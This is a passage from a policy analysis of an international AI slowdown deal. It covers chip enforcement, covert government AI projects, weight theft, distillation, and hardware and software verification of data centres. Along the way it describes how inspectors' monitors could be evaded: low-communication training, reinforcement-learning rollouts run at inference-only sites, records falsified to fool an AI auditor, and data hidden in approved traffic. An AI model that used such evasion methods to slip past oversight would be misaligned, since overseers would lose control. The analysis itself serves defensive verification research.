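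Kokotajlo's answer is total research transparency, with logs published in real time, so that outsiders would notice a breach much sooner than auditors who visit once a month would. This helps against a company that does something alarming in the open, but not against a government that can falsify the logs.

Even if no one falsifies the logs, they may be ambiguous. In a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the blogger 1a3orn compares them with the radar stations that watch for nuclear missiles. A launch is unmistakable, but a panel of experts might disagree about whether the logs show an intelligence explosion.

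Davidson also worries that a government might not be able to destroy the chips in time. The country that broke the deal might have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips and have troops ready to fly in and defend its data centres. He proposes banning each country's forces from anywhere near the country that hosts its chips. If a third power such as Europe caught up in AI, it would presumably put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy the ones within China's reach if Europe broke the deal, and couldn't stop China and Europe from cheating together.

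His greatest worry is that a government could destroy the chips but would choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects retaliation. Under Plan A, the country enforcing the deal strikes first, so fear of retaliation discourages enforcement. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own to retaliation. It also wouldn't improve its chances in the race, because the United States could already have copied its best models out of the data centres. In 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent, but the chips in cold storage would be split 80 to 8. By enforcing the deal, China would go from having about half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

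China would therefore enforce the deal only if it thought an intelligence explosion was intolerably dangerous for everyone. Enforcing it would also do increasing economic damage. Destroying chips alone would not be enough, because chip factories and robots could quickly replace them, so Plan A puts the factories and robots in exposed zones too. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against such a threat.

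Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous and says it should be, because otherwise governments would destroy each other's chips over tariffs. He accepts that a future president might call the other countries' bluff and go ahead with superintelligence. But he argues that those countries would hold back only if they thought the risk was fairly low, which would still be better than what he expects without a deal.

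That reply is only partly convincing, because governments would weigh the risk against what they would lose by acting. If a government thought that losing its AI economy was a fifth as bad as losing everything, it would rationally tolerate a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. It would tolerate a higher risk as more of the economy came to depend on AI. One reader of Forethought's essay suggests that good enough verification would solve most of the problems Davidson raises, but it wouldn't solve this one. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but no person would be able to catch a false alarm.

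Davidson also worries that Plan A would strengthen China. China is well behind in both compute and algorithms, but under the plan it would gain compute and could read everyone's research. If the deal broke down and nobody destroyed any chips, China would be in a much better position to win the race. Even if both sides destroyed their chips, China would keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory would make one person dictator of the world. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship. Kokotajlo points out that the United States keeps its lead in compute throughout the scenario, though on Davidson's figures that lead shrinks from tenfold to less than twofold.

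### Limiting chips and advancing through software

Davidson would instead ban new chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through software. If the deal broke down, companies would still have to build the extra compute before they could use it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the wait. Governments could use the delay to negotiate again.

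A chip ban might not prevent an intelligence explosion on existing chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates how fast software could improve if research labour became unlimited while compute stayed fixed. With one common estimate of how well labour replaces compute, progress could never exceed 6 times today's pace. Across the range of economists' estimates, the limit varies from 2 to 100 times. A chip ban would probably be enough to prevent an explosion if the limit were 2 times today's pace, but at 100 times, a year's progress would take less than four days.

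The alternative would also give up the safety advantages of compute. Davidson accepts that large models with readable reasoning are probably safer than small ones that think in neuralese, and he calls this "a big deal". But he thinks people will have to learn to align neuralese systems eventually. Under Plan A, very capable AIs would do that work after humans had handed over to them, whereas under his alternative people would do it earlier with the help of weaker AIs.

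He recommends starting with software because it keeps more options open. Over time, governments will learn whether they can detect breaches quickly and eliminate secret projects. If they start with software and it proves too dangerous, they can build more chips, although that takes a while. If they start with chips and find they can't enforce the deal, they have to destroy data centres and factories that people depend on.

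Software progress is also irreversible, which weakens this argument. If a dangerous algorithm leaked during the software phase, building more chips later would make it more dangerous. To address leaks, Davidson proposes better security, algorithms that need large scale, and software that runs badly on a secret project's hardware. But security conflicts with Plan A's transparency, and would conflict more if most progress came from software.

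Software progress is also harder to predict. A reader of Forethought's essay also objected that somebody might invent a new kind of AI that learns from very little data. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the commenter who called such breakthroughs rare added that they would be more worrying if Plan A greatly increased the effort to find them. A chip ban might have that effect, since companies that couldn't buy more chips would have more reason to spend money on algorithms.

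### What a worked-out version would have to specify

Nobody has yet written out the software-led alternative in as much detail as Plan A. It would need a cap on total computing power, because companies could get around a cap on the number of chips by replacing old ones with better ones. It would also need a rule on whether companies could replace chips at all. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks that most chips fail after about five years of use, in which case a ban on replacements would steadily shrink the stock. Another warns that letting research on better chips continue would make the next race faster.

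The alternative, a chip ban, would need a limit on how fast software may improve, a way to measure that progress, and somebody with the authority to stop a company that exceeded the limit. It would have to specify what research companies publish and what they share only with inspectors. It would also need a new way to punish cheating, because Plan A leaves only the data centres built after the deal exposed to attack, and under a chip ban there would be none. The existing ones are mostly on home soil, where an attack is most likely to start a war.

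Davidson's argument about options depends on governments being willing to change course, so they should agree in advance on what would make them do it. For example, they could allow more chips if researchers failed to align neuralese systems by a set date. They could also take a middle course from the start and let compute grow tenfold in total. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, an intelligence explosion that would otherwise take a year would then take about two months, and companies would still have some spare compute for safety. To choose between these versions, the group could run each through its existing models of takeoff and secret projects, assuming the same yearly chance that the deal breaks down.

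## Secret projects, stolen models and distillation

A slowdown fails if a government can build superintelligence in secret, whether the agreement limits chips or algorithms. The AI Futures Project calls such a programme a covert project. In its model, a government keeps back some chips before the deal starts, and its rival may or may not find out. The project then uses algorithms from public research and adds its own. The model estimates how many years a project with so few chips would need to become dangerous.

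The main case is a Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the deal, while the American government carries out Plan A competently. If China is competent too, it could hold between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) when the deal starts, without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". A reader quotes this estimate in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's follow-up post.

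### Reconciling the estimates

Several other figures for hidden compute are in circulation, and they measure different things. The table converts them using the world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents that one of the authors gives for the start of 2029. (The declaration threshold in the scenario implies 280 million during the deal's first year, which would make the converted percentages 40 percent larger.)

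| Figure | What it describes | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1.4 percent | What a competent Chinese effort could divert, 80 percent interval | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| 1.5 million | The median estimate, before allowing for detection | 1.5 million (0.75 percent) |
| About 500,000 | What the secret project has in the branch of the story where China cheats | 500,000 (0.25 percent) |
| 1 percent | The most that each country believes the other could be hiding after a year of inspections | 2 million |
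| 1.5 percent | The missing chips in Alexander's essay | 3 million |

The 1.5 million and the 500,000 are both inside the interval. Alexander's figure is slightly above it and looks like the top end rounded up. That would fit his Astral Codex Ten essay, which describes a China that has cheated as much as it can.

The phrase "before accounting for detection" confused the reader who quoted the interval, since the interval already excludes diversions that would give the United States clear proof. The most likely explanation is that a government might move its chips without leaving proof and still be caught years later, when the project needs power, staff and spare parts. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch announcement, an author writes that somebody would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, but that the team is less sure of this than of the effect of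 later inventions such as lie detectors.

### Whether it would take more than a decade

Another reader of the announcement was baffled by how slowly the secret project advances in the branch where China cheats. Superintelligence arrives in early 2031 in the race branch, so a pause that begins around 2030 leaves about a year of work remaining. By this reader's dating, the secret project reaches top-expert AI only in 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. The author replied that the project has very little compute. It has 500,000 H100-equivalents, whereas about half of the world's 200 million were going to AI research.

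One way to check this is to use the estimate that ten times less compute makes takeoff 6 times slower. The secret project has 200 times less compute than all 100 million H100-equivalents used for research, so a one-year takeoff would take 62 years. A fairer comparison is with a leading company's share, because the world's companies don't pool their chips and takeoff in the race branch happens inside one of them. The table supposes, only for illustration, that the leader has a fifth of the research compute, or 20 million H100-equivalents.

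The last column adds the year before takeoff. In Plan A, the deal starts about a year before the Automated Coder, so roughly two years of work remain. The AI Futures Project's simulations suggest a factor of about 5 per tenfold cut for the first year.

| Hidden compute | One year of takeoff, against all 100 million | One year of takeoff, against a leader with 20 million | Both remaining years, against the leader |
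|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 62 years | 18 years | 31 years |
| 1.5 million | 26 years | 7.5 years | 14 years |
| 3 million | 15 years | 4.4 years | 8 years |

On these assumptions, the "more than a decade" figure holds for the median estimate but fails if China hides as much as Alexander supposes. It would also fail at the median if governments acted a year later, when only takeoff remained. An early start is therefore one of the strongest protections against covert projects. The AI Futures Project also says that covert projects are much more worrying if Plan A begins deep into an intelligence explosion.

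The scenario gives about 14 years for 500,000 H100-equivalents, much less than the 31 in the table. Public research probably explains part of the gap, because the table leaves out any outside help to the secret project. The authors guess, very roughly, that two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under total research transparency. If legal researchers made software 1.3 times as efficient each year, it would be 14 times as efficient after a decade, and a project that captured two thirds of that growth on a log scale would gain about sixfold. If software efficiency doubled each year, the project would gain about a hundredfold, which would more than make up for its missing chips.

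Less transparency would reduce the leak of algorithmic progress. Plan A's rough guess is that 47 percent of progress would escape if researchers worked inside a guarded site that released only redacted reports, and 14 percent if the researchers never left the site. With software doubling each year, the secret project would gain 26-fold in the first case and 2.6-fold in the second. Plan A still favors transparency, on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than covert projects. That choice is reasonable only if the Consortium keeps algorithmic progress slow, which critics doubt it could do.

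Chip failures would slow the project further. If a tenth of the remaining hidden chips failed each year, only about a third would still work after ten years. A secret project could run its chips less hard to make them last longer, but then it would get less done.

Even a successful secret project might not be dangerous at first. In the story, legal companies reach top-expert AI in 2035, eight years before the secret project does, and by then they have tens of thousands of times more chips. The secret project becomes a threat when it passes the level at which the Consortium has stopped.

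### The objection from a more efficient algorithm

These calculations assume that AI will continue to need enormous amounts of compute. One critic commenting on the launch announcement expects researchers to find and publish a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. A reader of the follow-up post estimates that a human brain does about a million billion operations per second, and that 1.5 million H100-equivalents can do at least 1.5 million times as many. If somebody learned to build a brain-like AI and ran it at 100 times human speed, it would gain 25 years of experience in three months.

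An author replied that the risk of such leaks is why Plan A relies on compute for progress. That risk is a good reason to discourage the discovery, but discouragement doesn't help once somebody has made it. A method that made every use of compute ten times more efficient would let 500,000 chips do the work of 5 million. A takeoff that took a leader with 20 million chips one year would then take the smaller project about three years instead of 18.

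A secret project could also use methods that the Consortium had banned. If safety rules kept companies operating legally from working on the most efficient kinds of AI, the secret project could still work on them.

The critic would criminalize spreading AI discoveries and let only researchers with security clearances see them, with Chinese officials stationed in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then know of any very efficient algorithm, and each could run it without the other's knowledge. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from small groups, but the United States and China are the most likely to run covert projects. The critic accepted that the situation would still be very bad and valued the restrictions mainly for the delay. One of the authors added that such rules would probably make it harder for the public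 to judge AI risks.

The Consortium would therefore need early warning of more efficient algorithms as well as better estimates of hidden compute. It could, for instance, publish each year the smallest amount of compute that can reproduce the previous year's best model. If that amount fell tenfold in a year, the Consortium would know that its decade was running out.

### Evidence from chip smuggling

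US export controls provide the best evidence of how many chips a government can lose track of. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock at the time and about a third of China's.

The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, they started with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents left the legal supply chain or went missing. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases raised the total to about 530,000. Second, they estimated how many dealers sell smuggled chips in China and how many chips each one sells, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates agree fairly well, but the first depends heavily on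 a guess about the share of smuggling that is detected. The researchers used a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Three percent is more than double the top of Plan A's interval, but today's export controls are much weaker than what Plan A proposes. American inspectors can't count chips inside Chinese data centres, and Chinese law allows dealers to sell smuggled chips. Most smuggled chips presumably run in ordinary commercial data centres, where Plan A's inspectors could find them.

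A covert project, however, would have a government helping to hide it, while today's smugglers mostly have to hide from American officials. The chips already smuggled would also be enough, since Epoch AI's central estimate exceeds the 500,000 H100-equivalents in the story, although many of those chips will be old by 2030. If smugglers kept getting 3 percent of a growing stock into China, they would have brought in 6 million by 2029, four times the group's median for a secret project.

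The evidence can be ambiguous. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The location of the other roughly 50,000 is not in the records. Under Plan A, one government would have to decide whether a gap like that was a clerical error, a theft or a breach of the treaty.

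Finding hidden chips gets harder as compute grows. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, and 0.01 percent of that is 6 million. A search that found 99 percent of compute in 2029 would miss 2 million H100-equivalents, but the same success rate in 2034 would miss 600 million. Plan A relies on its monitored sites and "continue" messages to control new chips. To keep the hidden total at 2 million, the share of compute that escapes those controls would have to be about 300 times smaller than the share missed in the 2029 search.

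### Steps to take before a deal

One open question in the follow-up post is which early actions by governments or companies would make covert projects much less viable. The modelled covert project begins a year before the deal, so the most useful records are those made before anyone has a reason to falsify them. Inspectors could check declarations against a register of every large sale of AI chips, with serial numbers and a physical check of where the chips went.

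Governments can also check where chips are. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, suggests that the Commerce Department require foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China before they can import more. It also wants intelligence agencies to share information on the scale and location of smuggling with the officials who enforce export controls. A chip can prove its rough location remotely by signing messages with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

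The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation. It also proposes building one fully verifiable data centre and holding prize competitions for verification technology. Unlike a treaty, independent monitoring works before negotiations begin, when a government would be moving its chips. But it is better at finding a few large sites than many small ones, and developers are getting better at training a single model across several sites.

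Location checks and sales records probably deserve priority over searches for hidden buildings, since few companies make AI chips and a building could be anywhere. Based on the figures in the table above, reducing the hidden chip stock from 1.5 million to 500,000 would make takeoff last 2.4 times as long.

Auditors could test how well tracking works by running trials with willing cloud companies. The companies would leave some chips out of their declarations and record how many, and auditors who didn't know the number would try to find them from sales records, power use and site visits. Repeated trials would measure a detection rate, which nobody can do with real smuggling because the total is unknown. The rate would overstate how well auditors could detect chips hidden by a hostile government, but it would replace a guess between 10 and 80 percent with a measured upper limit.

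The risk of a secret project also depends on whether China would want one. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence. This makes a secret project less likely at present, but it is weak evidence about 2029, when AI in the scenario is close to automating its own research.

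### Whether anyone can know that weights are safe

A secret project that stole a finished model would skip years of training. The theft would be most valuable after 2035, when the legal companies have top-expert AI. In the race branch, going from top-expert AI to superintelligence takes a few months. If it takes three months for a leader with 20 million H100-equivalents, a project with a stolen model and 1.5 million H100-equivalents would need about two years, and a project with 500,000 would need more than four. The larger project could reach superintelligence by 2037, three years before the Consortium plans to trust its AIs.

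In the scenario, training resumes in January 2030 because the Consortium quickly becomes confident in its defences. That date can slip, but the AI Futures Project considers it "somewhat loadbearing" that governments can eventually agree on whether theft is possible. If they never agree, Plan A becomes an indefinite halt.

The technical problem is to let people use a model without letting its weights out. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* proposes fortress-like data centres, modelled on the sealed rooms where US defence organisations handle secrets. It notes that weight files can run to terabytes, but anyone with unrestricted access can easily copy them. Plan A would therefore limit the total data leaving a research campus to about one megabyte per second and publish a copy of everything that leaves.

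Under a limit of one megabyte per second, a 10-terabyte model could be stolen over the network in about four months. Astral Codex Ten says it would take decades, which is true only if a thief can secretly use just a small share of the traffic. At 1 percent, the theft would take about 32 years. The safety of the weights thus depends on how much hidden information somebody can slip into approved messages. A reader of the launch announcement complains that the plan gives precise confidence levels for counting compute but none for this, and thinks researchers could put a limit on it.

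The weights also need protection outside research campuses, because companies must copy them to the data centres that serve customers, which send out far more than a megabyte per second. The plan relies on equipment there to check that everything sent out is a genuine answer from the model. A thief could also take the weights without using the network. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) treats physical access, staff, suppliers of hardware and software, and signals that equipment gives off as separate security problems. The two governments would have to agree on defences for all of them, since a weakness in any one could be enough for a theft.

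A test team can prove that a model can be stolen by stealing it, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model is secure, because the team may just be less skilled than a foreign intelligence service. The best attackers also work for the states that are negotiating, and a state that knew how to steal the weights would want its rival to believe they were safe, so that training would resume.

One partial solution is for companies to fill a secure data centre with random files the size of a model and offer a large prize to anyone who can prove they copied one. If nobody claimed the prize after a year or two, governments would have some evidence that the security works, without having risked a real model. They wouldn't learn much about whether rival states could steal one, because those states could forgo the prize and save their method for later.

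However, governments may not need certainty in 2030. Plan A says that leaks of weaker models would be harmful but not necessarily fatal, and that strong protection probably becomes necessary once AI matches top human experts. The Consortium could therefore tie each increase in capability to a security test. Defenders would then have several years to learn from failures, instead of having to get a single decision right in January 2030. But in the meantime, a secret project could steal a moderately capable model and use it to speed up its own research.

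### What a rival gains by distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anyone who can use a model can collect its answers without breaking into the developer's systems. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could reach. A limit on each account would have done little to slow this, so a company has to recognise that thousands of accounts are connected.

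The accusation shows that companies will go to great lengths to distil a rival's model. It doesn't show how much capability they gained, because nobody outside them knows how good their models would have been otherwise. Plan A needs an estimate of this gain, and the follow-up post calls for better ways to bound it, since the plan promises people everywhere access to advanced AI and a secret project could pose as ordinary customers.

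Plan A's openness adds to the danger of distillation. Companies could look for suspicious use of the best models, because customers would get full privacy only with models behind the frontier. But the research campuses would make their AIs' written reasoning, which is excellent training material, available to the public on request. Limiting a channel to one megabyte per second would protect the weights fairly well but do little to stop distillation. The channel could still carry about 32 terabytes a year, and if 1 percent of that were reasoning, it would come to around 80 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

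Distillation usually gives a student model few capabilities that its teacher lacks, so distillation alone would probably not take a secret project past the legal frontier. But it could bring the project close to that frontier, and the project's own research would start from there. If distillation worked perfectly, it would be as dangerous as weight theft. In practice, the student needs enough compute to learn from the teacher's outputs, and it may imitate answers without learning to solve unfamiliar problems.

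Laboratories could measure the gain from distillation directly by training several identical models, giving each a different number of exchanges with a stronger model, from a hundred thousand to a billion, and testing them on new problems that take many steps to solve. Half of the models would see the stronger model's reasoning and half would see only its answers. For each model, the researchers would work out how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If ten million exchanges improved a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could train as though it had 5 million.

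How the gain changed with the number of exchanges collected would matter as much as its size. If it levelled off after a few million exchanges, the Consortium would have its bound, but limiting sales wouldn't help because a project could easily collect that many. If the gain kept growing, it would help to limit how much any group of customers could collect and to hide the models' reasoning. The Consortium could also delay public access to each new model by a year or two. That would keep distillers further behind, but everyone else who was supposed to benefit would also have to wait.

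## Checking what data centres do and whether people tell the truth

Inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. During the training pause in the first year of Plan A's deal, each government needs evidence that the other's data centres run only finished models. The AI Futures Project therefore asks first for inference-only retrofits, equipment that would provide this evidence at existing sites. It also wants faster work on privacy-preserving AI auditing and lie detectors, both of which could expose a covert project.

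A retrofit only has to make training much slower, not impossible. Suppose a government has hidden 0.75 percent of the world's compute, the group's median estimate, and has another 20 percent in monitored data centres. If the retrofit makes training there 27 times slower, the monitored chips give a government that cheats no more training capacity than the hidden ones. If it makes training a thousand times slower, they add less than 3 percent to the capacity of the hidden chips, and further effort is better spent on finding the hidden chips.

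### Limiting traffic between racks

Training moves far more data than inference. When thousands of chips train a model together, they keep exchanging corrections to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, one set of corrections is about a terabyte, even in a compact format. During inference, the prompts entering a rack (a cabinet of chips that work as a unit) and the answers leaving it come to a few megabytes per second.

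The simplest retrofit removes the fast network that links the racks and caps traffic on the slower one that carries prompts and answers. Under a cap of 10 megabytes per second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one set of corrections. Experiments in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the American nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), show that such limits separate training from inference. Inspectors need to know only how much data moves, so the cap exposes no business secrets or customer data.

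The weak point is training that needs little communication, in which each rack trains its own copy of the model for a while and then shares a compressed update. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, shared updates only every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold. If the same ratios worked for a trillion weights and each step took ten seconds, a rack would compute for 5 minutes and then spend about 46 minutes sending its update. Training would be about ten times slower. That slowdown is too small by the standard above, because 20 percent of the world's compute would still do the work of 2 percent. The slowdown could be much larger, because Covenant-72B used only about 20 copies and a frontier data centre would need thousands.

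Wiping each rack's memory at intervals would make this kind of training harder, because it would erase any training progress not yet sent elsewhere. Inspectors would then let the rack reload only approved weights. In a first test by the hardware firm Amodo Design, a provable wipe took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. At that speed, a rack that worked for a day between wipes would be idle half the time. Moving the storage drives out of the racks might cut the wipe to 43 minutes, or about 3 percent of each day.

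A traffic cap also works badly for some products. Ten megabytes per second is enough for about 16 high-definition video streams, so racks that generate video would need a higher limit, which would also make cheating easier.

### Rerunning a sample of the outputs

Inspectors can learn more by checking what the traffic contains. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose network taps, devices that intercept data on every cable between a group of chips and the outside world. The check would go as follows:

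1. The tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
2. Inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the data behind them.
3. The operator puts the data into a sealed computer, which runs the approved model again on the recorded prompts.
4. The inspectors learn whether the new answers match the recorded ones.

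If the data centre had been sending out updates to a model's weights, the approved model would not reproduce them. A small random sample is enough to catch this. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, they miss every false one with probability (1 − f)^n. If one record in a thousand is false, 5,000 checks would miss every false record less than 1 percent of the time.

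Rerunning a computation doesn't always give exactly the same result, even when nobody is cheating, because chips that add numbers in parallel may round them differently each time. A cheat could hide messages in these differences. Software that forces identical results already exists, and developers who use it report that it slows their systems by about 5 percent or less.

A match also proves little if the program that produced the answer was a training program, and inspectors may not be allowed to read the code to check. They could instead limit what each answer may depend on. A reply to even a million-token prompt needs only the approved weights, about 2 megabytes of text and a modest amount of computation. A single training step for a trillion-weight model also needs the current state of the training run, which is more than 10 terabytes, or about five million times the size of the text.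 Any limit between those two sizes on data other than the approved weights would allow the reply and block the training step.

Cryptography may eventually make the sealed computer unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data in it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve, which proves that a reply came from a model the company had committed to in advance. Generating a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much compute as running the model, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is too much to prove every reply, but an operator that used 0.1 percent of its compute for proofs could cover a sample of about one reply in 95,000, even at the higher figure.

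Neither reruns nor proofs show what the other chips in the building are doing, so inspectors would also need physical measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a monitor that compares the current a chip draws with a reference recording of the declared work. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with a monitor on each of its 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. The method also fails if the reference recording is corrupt, so someone other than the operator would have to make it.

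### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning alternates between two steps. A model makes many attempts, called rollouts, at a problem, and a training program then grades them and adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Producing rollouts is inference, and it can take up much of the compute. A government could therefore produce rollouts in monitored data centres and adjust the weights on a small hidden cluster. Inspectors at the monitored data centres would see an approved model answering prompts and have no reason to object.

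Closing this gap requires knowing what the answers are for. Dean and Larsen, two of the scenario's authors, propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that AI companies log all their compute and have outside auditors check the logs. They count rollouts as internal inference and then ask whether each use makes AI more capable. They say that their basic method would not withstand determined evasion, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. That may be accurate enough to slow a company down, but not to rule out a covert project, because 6 percent of a country's 20 percent share of the world's compute is 1.2 percent of the total, more than the AI Futures Project expects China to hide.

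Restricting which weights a data centre may run is more promising. Rollouts are most useful for training a model when they come from its current version. If monitored sites can run only approved, frozen weights, the hidden cluster has to train on rollouts from an older model, which become less useful as its own model changes. Inspectors would have to stop anyone from loading newer weights, and memory wipes and limits on incoming traffic would also help with this.

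*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that developers could probably work around the existing prototypes. It estimates that governments could gain at least a year with stricter measures, such as frequent wipes and accounting for nearly all of a site's computation, if they started early enough. The training pause in the scenario lasts about a year, after which training resumes and Plan A needs a different kind of check. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only methods. The alternative is to verify training itself, for example by checking that no run exceeds an agreed amount of computation. This is probably harder, but it would let some training continue.

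### Costs, lead times and prototypes

Alexander writes in his Astral Codex Ten essay that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. The initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, according to the July interview with Kokotajlo on 80,000 Hours, and would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. That initial cost works out to between $5 and $45 for each of the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario at the start of 2029. Lost working time could easily cost more, because a rack that stands idle 3 percent of the time loses more value than equipment worth 1 percent of its price.

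Several groups have built parts of the system. According to MIRI's paper on interconnect limits, Ulyssean built prototype network taps in 2025 and Amodo did so in 2026. Amodo has also built a bandwidth limiter for single trays of chips. *Fides*, an open-source project, lets programmers test the software side of the taps. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such methods at a meeting described in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

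A full retrofit is much further off than these prototypes suggest. *Fides* reports that, of the 17 pieces of engineering work the tap-and-rerun approach needs, Amodo rated only four as active and most of the others as not started or not on track. Some of the unsolved problems are basic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* leaves open whether splitting the light in a fibre-optic cable leaves a strong enough signal for both the chips and the tap, and whether factories could make enough taps in time.

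Official assessments have been more optimistic. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) listed the split of compute between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify "today or in the near future". That is plausible when the operator cooperates, but nobody has shown that inspectors could do it when a government is determined to cheat.

The delay matters because it determines how much a country would have to give up under a deal. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A president would then have to ask the country to give up its AI services as well as its training runs. For a deal in 2029, a two-year programme has to start in 2027, before either government in the scenario has shown any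 interest in one.

The best demonstration would be a contest in a working data centre. Engineers would install the retrofit, and an independent team with full control of the site's software would try to train a model without setting off an alarm. The organisers would publish how much slower the team's training was than normal and how much the retrofit slowed ordinary customers' work. These results would show whether the retrofit can reach the 27-fold slowdown without slowing customers' work unacceptably.

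### Auditing secrets without revealing them

Taps and sensors work at declared sites, but a covert project would more likely be in a military or intelligence facility, where no government would let foreign inspectors read the files. Lawfare notes that companies also want secrecy, because competitors could copy their methods.

An AI auditor could read records that a human inspector may not be allowed to see, because the AI can be erased afterwards, while a person would remember what was in them. Both governments would agree in advance on the auditing model, the question it would answer and the possible answers, such as "no AI training" or "possible violation". Technicians would run the model on a sealed computer, give it the facility's records and let out only the verdict. They would then wipe the computer so that the model couldn't pass on anything else it had read.

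Both sides have to trust this arrangement. The inspecting government needs to know that the agreed model ran on complete and genuine records, and the inspected government needs to know that nothing except the verdict got out. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, proposes using a data centre that both sides have verified. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* instead proposes that both sides trust only simple analogue parts, which anyone can inspect, and rely on repeated computation and cross-checks for everything else.

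Some parts of such a system exist, but no two rival governments have used one on real secrets. Many current processors can prove which software they are running, which is called remote attestation. To rely on this, China would have to trust security features in American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust those in Chinese chips. A proof like FlashProve's might show that the agreed auditor produced a verdict, but not that the verdict was right or that the auditor saw everything. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded work on the broader problem until September 2026 through the University of Birmingham's *Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification* project.

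The AI auditor's judgement may be harder to secure than the computer it runs on. The inspected government would have a copy of the model, having had to approve it, and could privately test falsified records until some passed. Network taps would help at declared sites, because their hashes show whether anyone has changed or removed a record, but an undeclared site would have no earlier hashes to compare. Researchers could measure the danger by hiding evidence of AI training in large archives of ordinary documents and paying a second team to get it past the auditor.

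### Lie detectors

A covert project needs engineers, suppliers, guards and officials, and it has to keep them quiet for years. If inspectors could reliably tell whether a person was lying, they could question a few dozen of the right people instead of searching for buildings. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the scenario's claim that agreements become more stable once lie-detection tests work, because a cheater would need an excuse for refusing one.

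Today's methods are far from that. A 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that unaided people average 54 percent accuracy, barely better than guessing. The US National Research Council reviewed the polygraph in 2003 and found that it performs well above chance but well below perfection when investigators ask about a specific incident. The council judged it too inaccurate for screening government employees. Brain scans can look more accurate when people don't try to beat them. In a small experiment published in 2011, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues detected every liar at first, but only a third of them once the participants made tiny, hidden finger and toe movements.

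Even a much better test would work poorly in a large group. Suppose inspectors question 10,000 people who work with chips, power or security, and 20 of them know about a covert project and lie. In the table, "90 percent accurate" means the test catches 90 percent of liars and clears 90 percent of honest people.

| Accuracy | People flagged if there is no project | People flagged if there is one | Share of those flagged who are lying |
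|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1,000 | 1,016 | 2 percent |
| 99 percent | 100 | 120 | 17 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 10 | 30 | 67 percent |

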